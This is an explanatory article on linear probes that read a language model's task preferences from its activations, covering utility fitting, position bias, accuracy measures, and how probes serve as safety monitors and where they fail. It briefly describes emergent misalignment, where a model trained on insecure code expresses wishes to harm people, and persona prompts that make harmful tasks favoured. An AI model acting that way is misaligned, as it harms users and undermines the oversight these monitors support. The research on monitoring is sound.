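# Linear Probes for Reading a Language Model's Preferences: How Reliable They Are and How Accurate Monitoring Needs Them to Be

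## What it means to read a preference with a probe

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It uses those numbers to predict something a person could not see by looking at them, such as whether a statement is true or a request is dangerous. Since 2025, several groups have fitted probes to preferences, particularly to which of two tasks a model will pick when it can do only one. Interest in these probes comes partly from the debate over AI welfare, where it matters whether these systems have anything resembling likes and dislikes, and partly from safety. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that the danger from an AI system depends on what it is inclined to do as well as on what it can do, so developers need a way to track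 its values. A probe might provide one, depending on how well it works and what the developer wants to use it for.

### Activations, layers and personas

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the list, mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs an updated version. These lists are the model's activations. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that anyone can download and that much of the preference research uses, has 62 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 6,200 lists. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights stay fixed after training. Activations carry a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised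 Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that "as lists of raw numbers, they are opaque to a human reader".

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how documents continue. Many documents contain people speaking, so predicting them well requires some model of what the speaker wants and would say next. In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its weights until the assistant's replies are closer to what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a character, the Assistant, which is one of many personas the model learned to produce in pre-training. A prompt or further training can bring up a different persona. For example, a model trained to answer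 ordinary programming requests with insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain this by saying that such code is better evidence of a malicious author than of a helpful one. They are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether anything besides the persona has aims of its own.

"The model's preference" may actually be the preference of the persona it is playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) raise this point in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They fit their main probe to the Assistant persona, which they obtain by giving the model a task without persona instructions. In their work, "preference" means only that the model reliably picks some things over others, which doesn't show whether it has feelings.

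### Fitting a linear probe

To build a probe, a researcher picks one layer and one token position and records the activations there. Call that list x. The probe multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

For example, with three activations x = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.4, 0.1, −0.6) and bias b = 0.2, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6. A real probe computes the same kind of sum over thousands of terms.

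The weights come from labelled examples. Where the label is a number, researchers usually fit them by ridge regression. For the task-choice probe of Gilg and colleagues the number is a utility, a value fitted to each task so that the differences between tasks predict which one the model picks. If yᵢ is the utility of task i and xᵢ the activations at the end of its prompt, ridge regression finds the w and b that make this quantity smallest:

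Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The sum on the left is the squared error of the predictions. The term on the right penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and a few thousand examples can match its training labels nearly perfectly by fitting chance patterns in the data. A larger α suppresses more of these chance patterns but, past some point, also suppresses the real pattern. Gilg and colleagues therefore split 6,000 tasks into 4,000 for fitting the weights, 1,000 for choosing α and 1,000 for testing the probe.

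For numerical labels the usual test score is the correlation between the predictions pᵢ and the true values yᵢ. With p̄ and ȳ for their averages,

r = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to each, leaves r unchanged. This suits utilities, which have no natural zero or unit. It is one reason *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the Gemma experiments, uses correlation as its main measure.

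When the label is yes or no, the standard method is logistic regression. It passes the same weighted sum through a curve that turns any number into a probability, P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and the 0.6 from the toy example gives about 65 per cent. Fitting finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty like the one in ridge regression.

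The whole procedure can require very little computation. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live model, works through an example with 2,000 internet comments, half of them toxic according to crowd ratings. The software recorded one list of activations per comment from GPT-2, a small, old language model, and fitted a logistic probe on 70 per cent of them. It used half of the rest to decide when to stop training and the other half to test the probe. Each run took about four minutes on a laptop.

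Test examples must not be used to fit a probe's weights or to make other choices about the probe, such as which layer it reads. Researchers commonly try a probe at many layers and keep the best one. If they pick the layer by its test score, that score overstates the probe's accuracy, because some layer will have done well partly by luck. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which fits logistic probes to detect harmful behaviour by AI agents, avoids this by choosing the probe beforehand and scoring it on the test set once.

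A good test score shows that the activations contain information about the preference that a weighted sum can extract, but not that the model uses that information when it chooses.

### Three things called "reading preferences"

Papers describe three different predictions as reading preferences, and they are easy to mix up because the method looks so similar each time.

Reading a preference can mean predicting the model's own choices. Researchers offer the model pairs of tasks, record which it picks and fit a probe to those choices. Mazeika and colleagues did an early version of this, but they asked the model which of two described states of the world it would prefer. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma and Qwen models choose which of two tasks to carry out, so their probes predict revealed preferences, which are inferred from what the model picks when it has to act.

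Other work uses probes to predict people's preferences. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, takes conversations in which a person chose one of two replies and runs both replies through a small model called Ouro. A probe on the activations can weakly predict which reply the person chose. It scores each reply and subtracts B's score from A's, which gives w·x_A − w·x_B because b cancels out. A positive result predicts that the person chose reply A. The labels record people's choices, and the model only processes the text, without expressing a preference at any point.

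The remaining target is the model's judgement of which text is better. Many developers use language models to grade writing, and *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get better grades than the models give when asked. The researchers show a model two texts in a prompt that ends by asserting that Choice 1 is, for example, the more coherent. A second, otherwise identical prompt ends by asserting Choice 2. They record the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtract the average for prompts with the same ending, which removes the ending's own effect. Then they fit a logistic regression to the difference between the two prompts' activations. The resulting probes agreed with human raters more closely than the same models' direct answers did. Since the raters also supplied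 the labels for fitting, the probes partly reflect the raters' judgement as well as the model's. A second version of the method is less affected by this problem because it needs no labels to find its direction.

A probe's accuracy concerns a model's preferences only when the probe predicts the model's choices. A model can grade one piece of ransomware as better written than another and still decline to write either. Mazeika and colleagues similarly warn against conflating a language model's own values with a reward model, which developers train on human ratings to guide post-training. Accuracy at predicting human taste is therefore not evidence, either way, about whether anyone can read what a model favours.

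The other two kinds of result are still relevant, for two reasons. First, they use the same kind of probe, so a mistake that inflates the accuracy of a human-preference probe can also inflate the accuracy of a choice probe. Second, post-training pushes models towards what people approve of, so the tasks a model picks will tend to be ones people would approve of. If activations carry information about human approval and about quality, as this work suggests, a probe fitted to the model's choices could be detecting either of those instead of the model's preference.

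### What a monitor does with a score

A monitor here is a system that checks a model while people are using it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes a text monitor, in which a second language model reads the first model's inputs and outputs, from an activation monitor, which is a probe. A probe is cheaper to run because the model has already computed its activations while answering. The probe adds only a weighted sum, whereas a second model of similar size could double the cost.

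A user might ask a model to choose between writing a phishing email aimed at pensioners and writing a leaflet that teaches pensioners to spot one. In its default persona, Gemma strongly avoids harmful requests, but *models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that a prompt casting it as a sadist made harmful requests its favourite kind of task by a wide margin. A developer would want to detect such a reversal, whether it came from a user's prompt or from retraining. Users rarely offer a choice of tasks in ordinary use, but the Gemma probe takes the activations from a single task, so a monitor could score the phishing request alone and compare the result with what such requests normally get.

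The most obvious use of the score is to set a threshold and step in whenever a harmful request scores above it. Google DeepMind already runs probes this way in Gemini, but to detect cyber misuse, which is a property of the user's request, rather than what the model favours. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, recommend two thresholds instead of one. The system uses the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and passes the uncertain cases to a larger model. In their tests this combination made fewer errors than the larger model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. OpenAI uses a longer chain to catch misbehaviour by its own models, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews cases, two stages of automated investigation and finally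 human responders.

Staff can also use the scores to rank cases for review. If they have time to read 200 conversations a day, they read the 200 with the highest scores and don't need a threshold. For this use, the scores only have to place the bad cases near the top.

The developer can instead track the mean score for harmful requests, without acting on any single conversation. They might compare this month's mean with last month's, or the means before and after retraining. Averaging over thousands of conversations largely cancels random errors in individual scores, but not an error that pushes every score in the same direction.

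### The argument for monitoring

The argument for using probes in this way has six premises. Its conclusion is that developers can rely on a probe to monitor for preferences they would object to.

1. The preference is stable enough to measure. If a model picks whichever task comes first in the prompt, it has no preference between the two, and there is nothing for a probe to read.
2. The reported accuracy is right. This is less of a formality than it sounds: Kirin has withdrawn the headline accuracies of an earlier version after finding faults in how it tested them.
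3. The probe reads the preference and not a correlate. If a model likes mathematics, a probe can predict many of its choices simply by recognising mathematics.
4. The probe works under the conditions of deployment. Researchers fit probes to tidy examples, usually in the default persona, and real conversations are longer and stranger. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones.
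5. The probe adds to what is visible from outside. A developer can already offer the model choices and read what it writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives Anthropic's reason for wanting more: as models improve, more of their reasoning takes place without appearing in the text.
6. The errors are tolerable for the use. An alarm that goes off in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations goes off 10,000 times in a million of them.

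The premises depend on one another. If premise 2 fails, premise 6 fails too, because error rates calculated from an inflated accuracy are also wrong. The phishing case links premises 3 and 4, since a probe that has only learned to give harmful requests a low score will keep doing so after the model comes to favour them. Premise 4 is hardest to meet when the model has left the persona the probe was built on, and the conversations a developer most wants to catch are likely to be of this kind.

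## How a model's preferences are measured

The argument for monitoring depends on a model having preferences stable enough to measure. If the model chose differently each time, or chose according to the layout of the question, the utilities fitted to its choices would mostly reflect how the questions were asked, and even a probe that predicted them perfectly would be of little use.

### From choices to utilities

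The basic measurement is a forced choice, in which the researcher asks the model to pick one of two options and does not allow a tie. Mazeika and colleagues collected mainly stated preferences, meaning answers that have no consequences. For example, they asked about receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measured revealed preferences by having models name their choice on the first line of the reply and then do the chosen task.

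A single answer is weak evidence of a preference, because language models pick their words partly at random and many tend to choose whichever option comes first (or second). Mazeika and colleagues therefore usually gave the model each prompt ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded the share of answers that favoured each. Gilg and colleagues showed each pair of tasks in one randomly chosen order, so that no task gains from its position over many pairs.

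Both groups turn the choices into utilities with a Thurstonian model, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in the 1920s for human judgements. It supposes that the value of an option varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and that the chooser takes whichever option is worth more at that moment. The chance of picking i over j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/√(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

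where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50 per cent, 1 into 84 per cent and 2 into 98 per cent. The mean μ is the option's utility. Researchers fit the model by maximum likelihood, meaning that they look for the values of μ and σ that make the observed choices most probable. If nᵢⱼ is the number of times the model picked i over j, they maximise

Σ nᵢⱼ log P(i over j)

over all the comparisons.

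For example, suppose a model can explain a proof, write a short story or sort a list alphabetically, and chooses between each pair of tasks 20 times, ten in each order. It picks the story over the list 16 times, the proof over the story 14 times and the proof over the list 18 times. For simplicity, set σ² to ½ for every task, which makes the denominator 1, and give the list a utility of 0, since only differences matter. Choosing the story over the list 16 times out of 20 implies a gap of 0.84 between them, and choosing the proof over the story 14 times out of 20 implies a gap of 0.52. These gaps add up to 1.37 between the proof and the list, but the direct comparison, 18 out of 20, implies only 1.28. The maximum likelihood estimates, which take all three results into account, are 0.82 for the story and 1.32 for the proof.

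If one count changes, so that the model picks the proof over the list only 8 times out of 20, the model usually prefers the proof to the story, the story to the list and the list to the proof. No three numbers can reproduce this cycle. The best fit puts the story and the proof both at about 0.25 and is off by 20 percentage points on every pair.

| Pair | Consistent choices | Fitted | Circular choices | Fitted |
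|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story over list | 80% | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| Proof over story | 70% | 69% | 70% | 50% |
| Proof over list | 90% | 91% | 40% | 60% |

The procedure produces utilities whether or not the preferences are coherent, so researchers have to check coherence separately. They can use the utilities to predict the model's choices on pairs they left out of the fit, or count cycles, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

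A set of 6,000 tasks makes almost 18 million pairs, too many to ask the model about. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs in which every option appears equally often and fit the utilities. They then ask about new pairs whose options have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, refit, and repeat. Close pairs are more informative because when the model always chooses the same option, its choices show only that the gap in utility is large.

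### How coherent the choices are

A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes and found that cycles became rarer as models grew, falling below 1 per cent in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the question inside software engineering logs.

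These results started the current line of work, but the list of outcomes made it fairly easy for a model's preferences to be coherent. The list included a devastating asteroid impact, a gift of ten dollars and the kayak, and a model can consistently rank the asteroid below the kayak without having much of a value system. The tasks that users bring are usually closer in desirability.

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test, with three experiments on 20 models from ten providers. In the first, the model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long, where the task was either tedious (converting temperatures) or creative (inventing metaphors). In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In the third, it picked one of two tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, and began work on it. The researchers cut these replies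 off at 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

The models took the short version more often when the work was tedious, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (r = −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles) and had stronger preferences (r = 0.51). So the trend Mazeika and colleagues reported for hypothetical outcomes also appears when a model has to do what it picks.

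### Whether the same utilities come back

Coherence within one round of questions doesn't guarantee that a second round would give the same answers. In one of two checks on Gemma-3-27B, Gilg and colleagues tested how much the utilities depended on the mix of tasks. The tasks came from five sources: real chatbot conversations, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set values against each other. They removed one source at a time, with all its comparisons, and fitted the utilities again. The remaining tasks' new utilities correlated with their original ones at between 0.931 (without general instructions) and 0.990 (without harmful requests). This is reassuring because utilities are relative, and a task might have scored well only because of the tasks it was compared with. But the refits reuse the remaining choices, so they cannot show that the model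 would make those choices again.

Their other check does bear on that. For 200 tasks they collected new choices after telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, where the original measurement had used no such instruction. The two sets of utilities correlated at 0.975. That is good repeatability, though for one model and for a prompt that describes what the model does by default. (Utilities under other personas can be very different, which is a separate problem for a probe.)

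The tasks range from algebra to advice on bribing officials, so a high correlation across them mostly reflects large differences between tasks. The order of two similar essay questions could be quite unstable without lowering the correlation much. Single choices can also be hard to predict even when the utility is stable. A model that picks the proof 14 times out of 20 in every round has a steady preference, but it still picks the other task 30 per cent of the time. For the default persona, the first premise looks sound for broad contrasts, such as mathematics against harmful requests, and less secure for close pairs.

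### What averaging does about position

Models can strongly favour an option because of its position. Wang and colleagues estimate this bias alongside the utilities, as a separate term in a Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1 when the two tasks were otherwise equally attractive, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by about 40 to 1. Models that reason before answering showed less position bias on average.

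Mazeika and colleagues argue that when a model has to choose between two options, it expresses indifference by picking the same position regardless of their order. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. Counting "always A" as a 50–50 split also made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices across many models.

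That account fits the car example well, but a lean of 257 to 1 will also hide real preferences. Suppose the proof is worth 0.5 more than the story, so that an unbiased model would pick it 69 per cent of the time, and coming first is worth 2. The model then picks the proof 99 per cent of the time when it comes first and 7 per cent when it comes second, an average of 53 per cent. Averaging keeps the direction of the preference but loses most of its size. A separate position term can recover the size if the lean is the same for every pair, which is an assumption. If the order is randomised without averaging, each comparison still carries the effect of its position. These errors largely cancel over many comparisons, but the remaining label noise lowers a probe's measured accuracy.

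Position bias also complicates the evidence on coherence, because Wang and colleagues count cycles in the raw choices, and a strong bias can create cycles. When they dropped the most strongly biased models, the trend on Quora questions weakened to r = −0.60. On the professional tasks it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42). They prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider choices incoherent whatever the cause. The cause matters for fitting a probe, because a researcher can correct for a habit of picking the first option but not for conflicting preferences.

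Gilg and colleagues also found an effect of position in the model's activations. They copied activations from the end of one choice prompt into a prompt that listed the same tasks in the opposite order, and this flipped the choice about 84 per cent of the time. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, the choice still flipped about 31 per cent of the time. The activations at the end of the prompt therefore partly encode which position to choose, regardless of the task listed there. Their preference probe uses prompts that contain a single task, so there is no choice of position for it to detect.

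### What averaging leaves alone: the format of the question

Swapping the order of the options doesn't correct for features that every question shares. If every question forces a choice between two options, asking even ten thousand questions won't show what the model would have done with a third.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this objection in *Randomness, Not Representation*, based on experiments with five leading models of the time. When they gave the models opinion-survey questions, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of the answer's text often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. They also had models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the result on three of the six cultural dimensions tested, and so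 did changing the model's role between hiring manager, applicant and career coach.

Khan and colleagues' most direct challenge is to a finding by Mazeika and colleagues, who inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint and also got a ranking of the countries. When they added a midpoint, the model chose "no preference" for every pair.

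They conclude that the format largely constructs the answer. Alternatively, developers may have trained GPT-4o to affirm that all lives are equal, and forced choices bring out a lean that its other answers would contradict. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a ranking if asked outright. The experiment fits both readings, but it exposes a weakness in how people interpret utilities, because utilities measure how reliably a model picks one option and not how much depends on the choice. A shopper who always takes the blue mug over the green one would get a large utility gap between them, even if she wouldn't pay a penny extra for blue.

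The two groups' results on wording conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice and varied how it was presented, while Khan and colleagues mostly changed the kind of answer they asked for. The groups also used different measures. A change that raises every rating equally shifts the average but does not affect a correlation.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. Between 48.2 and 100 per cent of each model's answers were neutral. Rankings built only from the remaining answers predicted the models' forced choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas better than rankings built from forced answers did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the researchers also allowed neutral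 answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained. Gilg and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both forced the choice between tasks, so it is unclear how many of their pairs the models would have rated equal.

### One ordering or several

The Thurstonian model also assumes that all the choices come from a single set of utilities, plus noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models, which compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They used every pair from sets of 50 items, in both orders and four wordings. They checked whether the choices followed a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half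 the time, it should pick i over k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The choices violated the rule more than noise would explain, even when they held the wording and the order fixed.

This is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues' method than it looks. The rule holds when every option has the same spread σ, but their version lets σ differ between options, and unequal spreads can break the rule without any cycle. But no values of μ and σ can produce a cycle of majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found at least one, in a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

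They propose that a model holds several internally consistent orderings and that each answer draws on one of them. A statistical model built this way often predicted held-out choices better than one with a single ordering. The number of orderings varied a lot. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller version of the model Gilg and colleagues studied, needed about two for the moral dilemmas and one for everything else.

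If they are right, averaging more answers only gives a more precise estimate of an average ordering that no single answer follows. A model that followed a benign ordering in 95 per cent of conversations and a malicious one in the other 5 per cent would have utilities that look benign. None of the four datasets involved choosing a task to carry out, so we don't know whether task preferences are mixed in this way.

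### Choosing and wanting

All of these methods measure dispositions to choose, which is all that Wang and colleagues and Gilg and colleagues mean by "preference". Philosophers usually take a desire to involve more, such as an inner state that helps cause the choice and also shows up in other ways, like how hard someone works for the thing. Choice data alone cannot establish that a model has such a state. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) notes that its techniques describe a model's observable behaviour, not the mechanisms that produce it.

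*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a test for the extra effort. The researchers fitted Thurstonian utilities in 28 combinations of model and subject area, and every fit predicted more than 85 per cent of held-out choices. They then gave the models tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome ranked high in the model's own utilities in some tasks and low in others. A model that wanted the high-ranked outcomes might be expected to write better entries for them, but the study found no reliable effect, according to Wang and colleagues' summary. Perhaps the models had no desires about these outcomes, but they may also have been unable to write any better, or have disregarded the sponsor's promise.

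A developer doesn't need to settle this question before monitoring a model. A model that reliably picks the phishing email over the leaflet is a problem whether or not it wants anything. But the tendency has to hold outside choices between two options, and the competition result is a reason to test whether it does.

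## What the accuracy figures mean

Researchers report the accuracy of preference probes in several ways, and the same probe can look excellent on one measure and mediocre on another. If the labels recording what was preferred contain errors, even a perfect probe will score below 100 per cent.

### Four scores for one probe

The correlation r measures how closely a probe's scores follow the utilities across the tasks. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the higher score to the option the model preferred, so random guessing gets 50 per cent.

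A monitor usually has the narrower job of picking out one kind of case, and other measures suit it better. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen problem case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. Once the developer sets a threshold, the monitor has a detection rate, the share of problem cases it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

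Suppose a probe's scores correlate with the utilities at 0.86, and both follow a bell curve. The developer wants to find the 1 per cent of tasks that the model likes most.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities | 0.86 |
| Pairwise accuracy on random pairs | 83% |
| AUROC, favourite 1% against the rest | 0.98 |
| Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | 59% |

The AUROC is high because it compares the model's favourite tasks with tasks from anywhere in the range, and most of those comparisons are easy. Pairwise accuracy is lower because many random pairs contain two tasks the model likes about equally. The detection rate is lower still because a threshold that leaves 99 per cent of ordinary tasks unflagged also misses about four in ten of the favourites.

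Something similar happens with real probes. Gilg and colleagues tested whether their probes, fitted only to task choices, also give different scores to true and false statements. The gap between the two average scores, in units of the scores' spread (Cohen's d), was 1.9 for Gemma and 1.27 for Qwen. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), or 0.91 for Gemma and 0.82 for Qwen, and at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate the Gemma probe would catch about a third of the false statements and the Qwen probe about 15 per cent. But Qwen's probe predicts utilities better (r = 0.943 against 0.867), so a developer who chose between the probes by correlation would pick the one that is worse at detecting false statements.

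### From correlation to pairwise accuracy

For normally distributed data there is an exact conversion:

expected pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula above follows from a result that Greiner published in 1909, and *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023), a finance paper, gives a short geometric proof. For two tasks picked at random, the probe orders the pair correctly when the difference between their utilities has the same sign as the difference between their probe scores. These two differences can be represented by a point that lands at random on a plane, with no direction favoured. The utility difference is the point's position along one line through the centre, the score difference is its position along another, and the angle δ between the lines satisfies cos δ = r. The signs differ only when the point lands in one of two opposite wedges, each of angle δ. Together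 the wedges cover δ/π of the plane, so the probe is right with probability 1 − δ/π, which equals the formula. For r = 0.86, δ is about 31 degrees, so the probe gets about 31/180, or 17 per cent, of pairs wrong and 83 per cent right.

The published pairwise accuracies are all lower than the formula predicts.

| Probe | r | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Gemma probe, default persona | 0.86 | 83% | 77% |
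| The same probe, with prompts that give the model new tastes | 0.63 | 72% | 66% |
| Probe for a Qwen model that Gilg and colleagues retrained to be sadistic | 0.71 | 75% | 66% |

These results could all be correct. The observed figure could fall short for at least three reasons, though we can only infer how much each contributes.

One possible reason for the gap between 83 and 77 per cent is that the formula predicts how often the probe agrees with the order of the utilities, while a test may score the probe against single choices. Even a probe that ordered every pair correctly would be wrong whenever the model picked the task it usually passes over. A footnote in *models have linear representations of what tasks they like* puts the highest attainable pairwise accuracy at about 87 per cent, because the fitted utilities don't perfectly reproduce the choices. If the probe ordered 83 per cent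 of pairs as the utilities do, the utilities matched 87 per cent of choices, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, the probe would match 0.83 × 0.87 + 0.17 × 0.13, or 74 per cent, of the choices. In practice both kinds of error should fall mostly on pairs with similar utilities, and this overlap makes the loss smaller. Noisy choices could therefore plausibly account for the whole gap.

Another is that the tested pairs may be closer in utility than random ones. The fitting procedure favours close pairs, so a test that uses the same pairs will be harder. For normal data with r = 0.86, the probe orders a pair correctly 99 per cent of the time when the utilities differ by two standard deviations, 88 per cent when they differ by one, 72 per cent when they differ by a half and 62 per cent when they differ by a quarter. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without some description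 of the pairs.

Finally, utilities may be far from normally distributed. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) states that Greiner's result requires the two quantities to follow a joint normal distribution, which Gemma's strong dislike of harmful requests makes doubtful. For example, a fifth of the tasks might be harmful, with utilities averaging four units below the rest and a standard deviation of one unit within each group. A probe that recognised only harmful requests would then correlate with the utilities at 0.85. But it could order only the 32 per cent of pairs that contain one task of each kind, and would do no better than chance on the others. Its pairwise accuracy would be 66 per cent, where the formula gives 82. A high correlation can therefore come from one large contrast. A probe that captures only that contrast may be enough to detect that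 a model has started to like harmful requests, but not to follow smaller changes in its preferences.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that the probe for the retrained model did worse than their main Qwen probe because the test set was smaller and because the retrained model sometimes refused tasks, which added noise to its utilities. A smaller test set makes the result less certain but doesn't bias it. Noise from refusals would lower the result, and the size of this effect can be estimated.

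### Correcting a correlation for noisy utilities

Suppose each measured utility is the true utility plus a random error. The errors add to the spread of the measured values without adding anything the probe could predict, so they lower the correlation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this, known as the correction for attenuation:

corrected r = observed r / √reliability

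The reliability of the measured utilities is the share of their variation that comes from the true utilities. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the utilities twice and correlating the results. Also dividing by the square root of the probe's reliability, as psychologists often do for a second measure, would be wrong here because a monitor has to use the probe's actual scores, errors included.

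For the main Gemma probe the correction is tiny. Gilg and colleagues' second measurement correlated with the first at 0.975, so r = 0.867 becomes 0.867/0.987, or about 0.878. The prompt differed slightly between the two, so this wasn't a pure repeat. The earlier Gemma write-up offers a cleaner one: three new runs with different random seeds gave utilities that correlated with the original at 0.94. With that reliability, its r of 0.86 becomes 0.887. Either way, noise in the utilities hides little of the probe's accuracy. (This is compatible with the 87 per cent limit on single choices, since each task's utility averages over about 15 comparisons.)

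The probe probably does read the retrained model less well. Its r is 0.71, compared with 0.94 for the main Qwen probe. Noise in the model's measured utilities could explain the whole drop only if their reliability were about 0.57, which would be very poor.

Spearman's correction accounts only for errors that differ from one measurement to the next. If the wording of the question makes a model favour short tasks, the same distortion appears in both rounds. The reliability then looks high, and the formula treats the distortion as part of the true preference.

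### The ceiling on accuracy, and how to correct for it

When each label records which of two options is preferred, a noisy label is one that has been flipped to the wrong option. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, a probe that is always right will agree with only 1 − e of them. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that no classifier can expect to score higher than this on fresh examples, and that a classifier that reaches this ceiling is right about the true labels. Researchers can therefore compare probes or layers on noisy labels and still pick the best one, if the noise really is random.

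A probe can exceed the ceiling on its own training examples by memorising the wrong labels. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a quarter of the labels are wrong. With eight training examples, a classifier fits every label, including the wrong ones, and classifies 75 per cent of clean test data correctly. With 32 examples, several at each point, the best fit matches only 75 per cent of the training labels but classifies all the clean data correctly.

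The same reasoning gives a correction for probes below the ceiling. Call the probe's true accuracy a. It agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

and therefore

a = (observed − e)/(1 − 2e)

If two raters make mistakes independently, each with probability e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². Researchers can measure how often the raters agree and solve for e.

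Kirin fitted a linear probe to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of people's choices between two chatbot replies. The probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5 per cent of pairs, where guessing would score 50 per cent. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the data, reports about 63 per cent agreement between people judging the same pair. Solving (1 − e)² + e² = 0.63 gives a labelling error rate, e, of 0.245. The ceiling on measured accuracy is then 75.5 per cent, and the probe's corrected accuracy is (0.615 − 0.245)/0.51, or about 73 per cent.

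The 63 per cent figure does not support such a large improvement very well. It measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who supplied the labels, not between two crowdworkers, and the two groups may not be equally careful. If the researchers were never wrong, all the disagreement would come from the crowdworkers, and e would be 37 per cent. The figure is also based on only about 320 examples, and sampling error alone could put the corrected accuracy between about 69 and 79 per cent. Bai and colleagues suspected that these examples were unrepresentative, because the preference model they had trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

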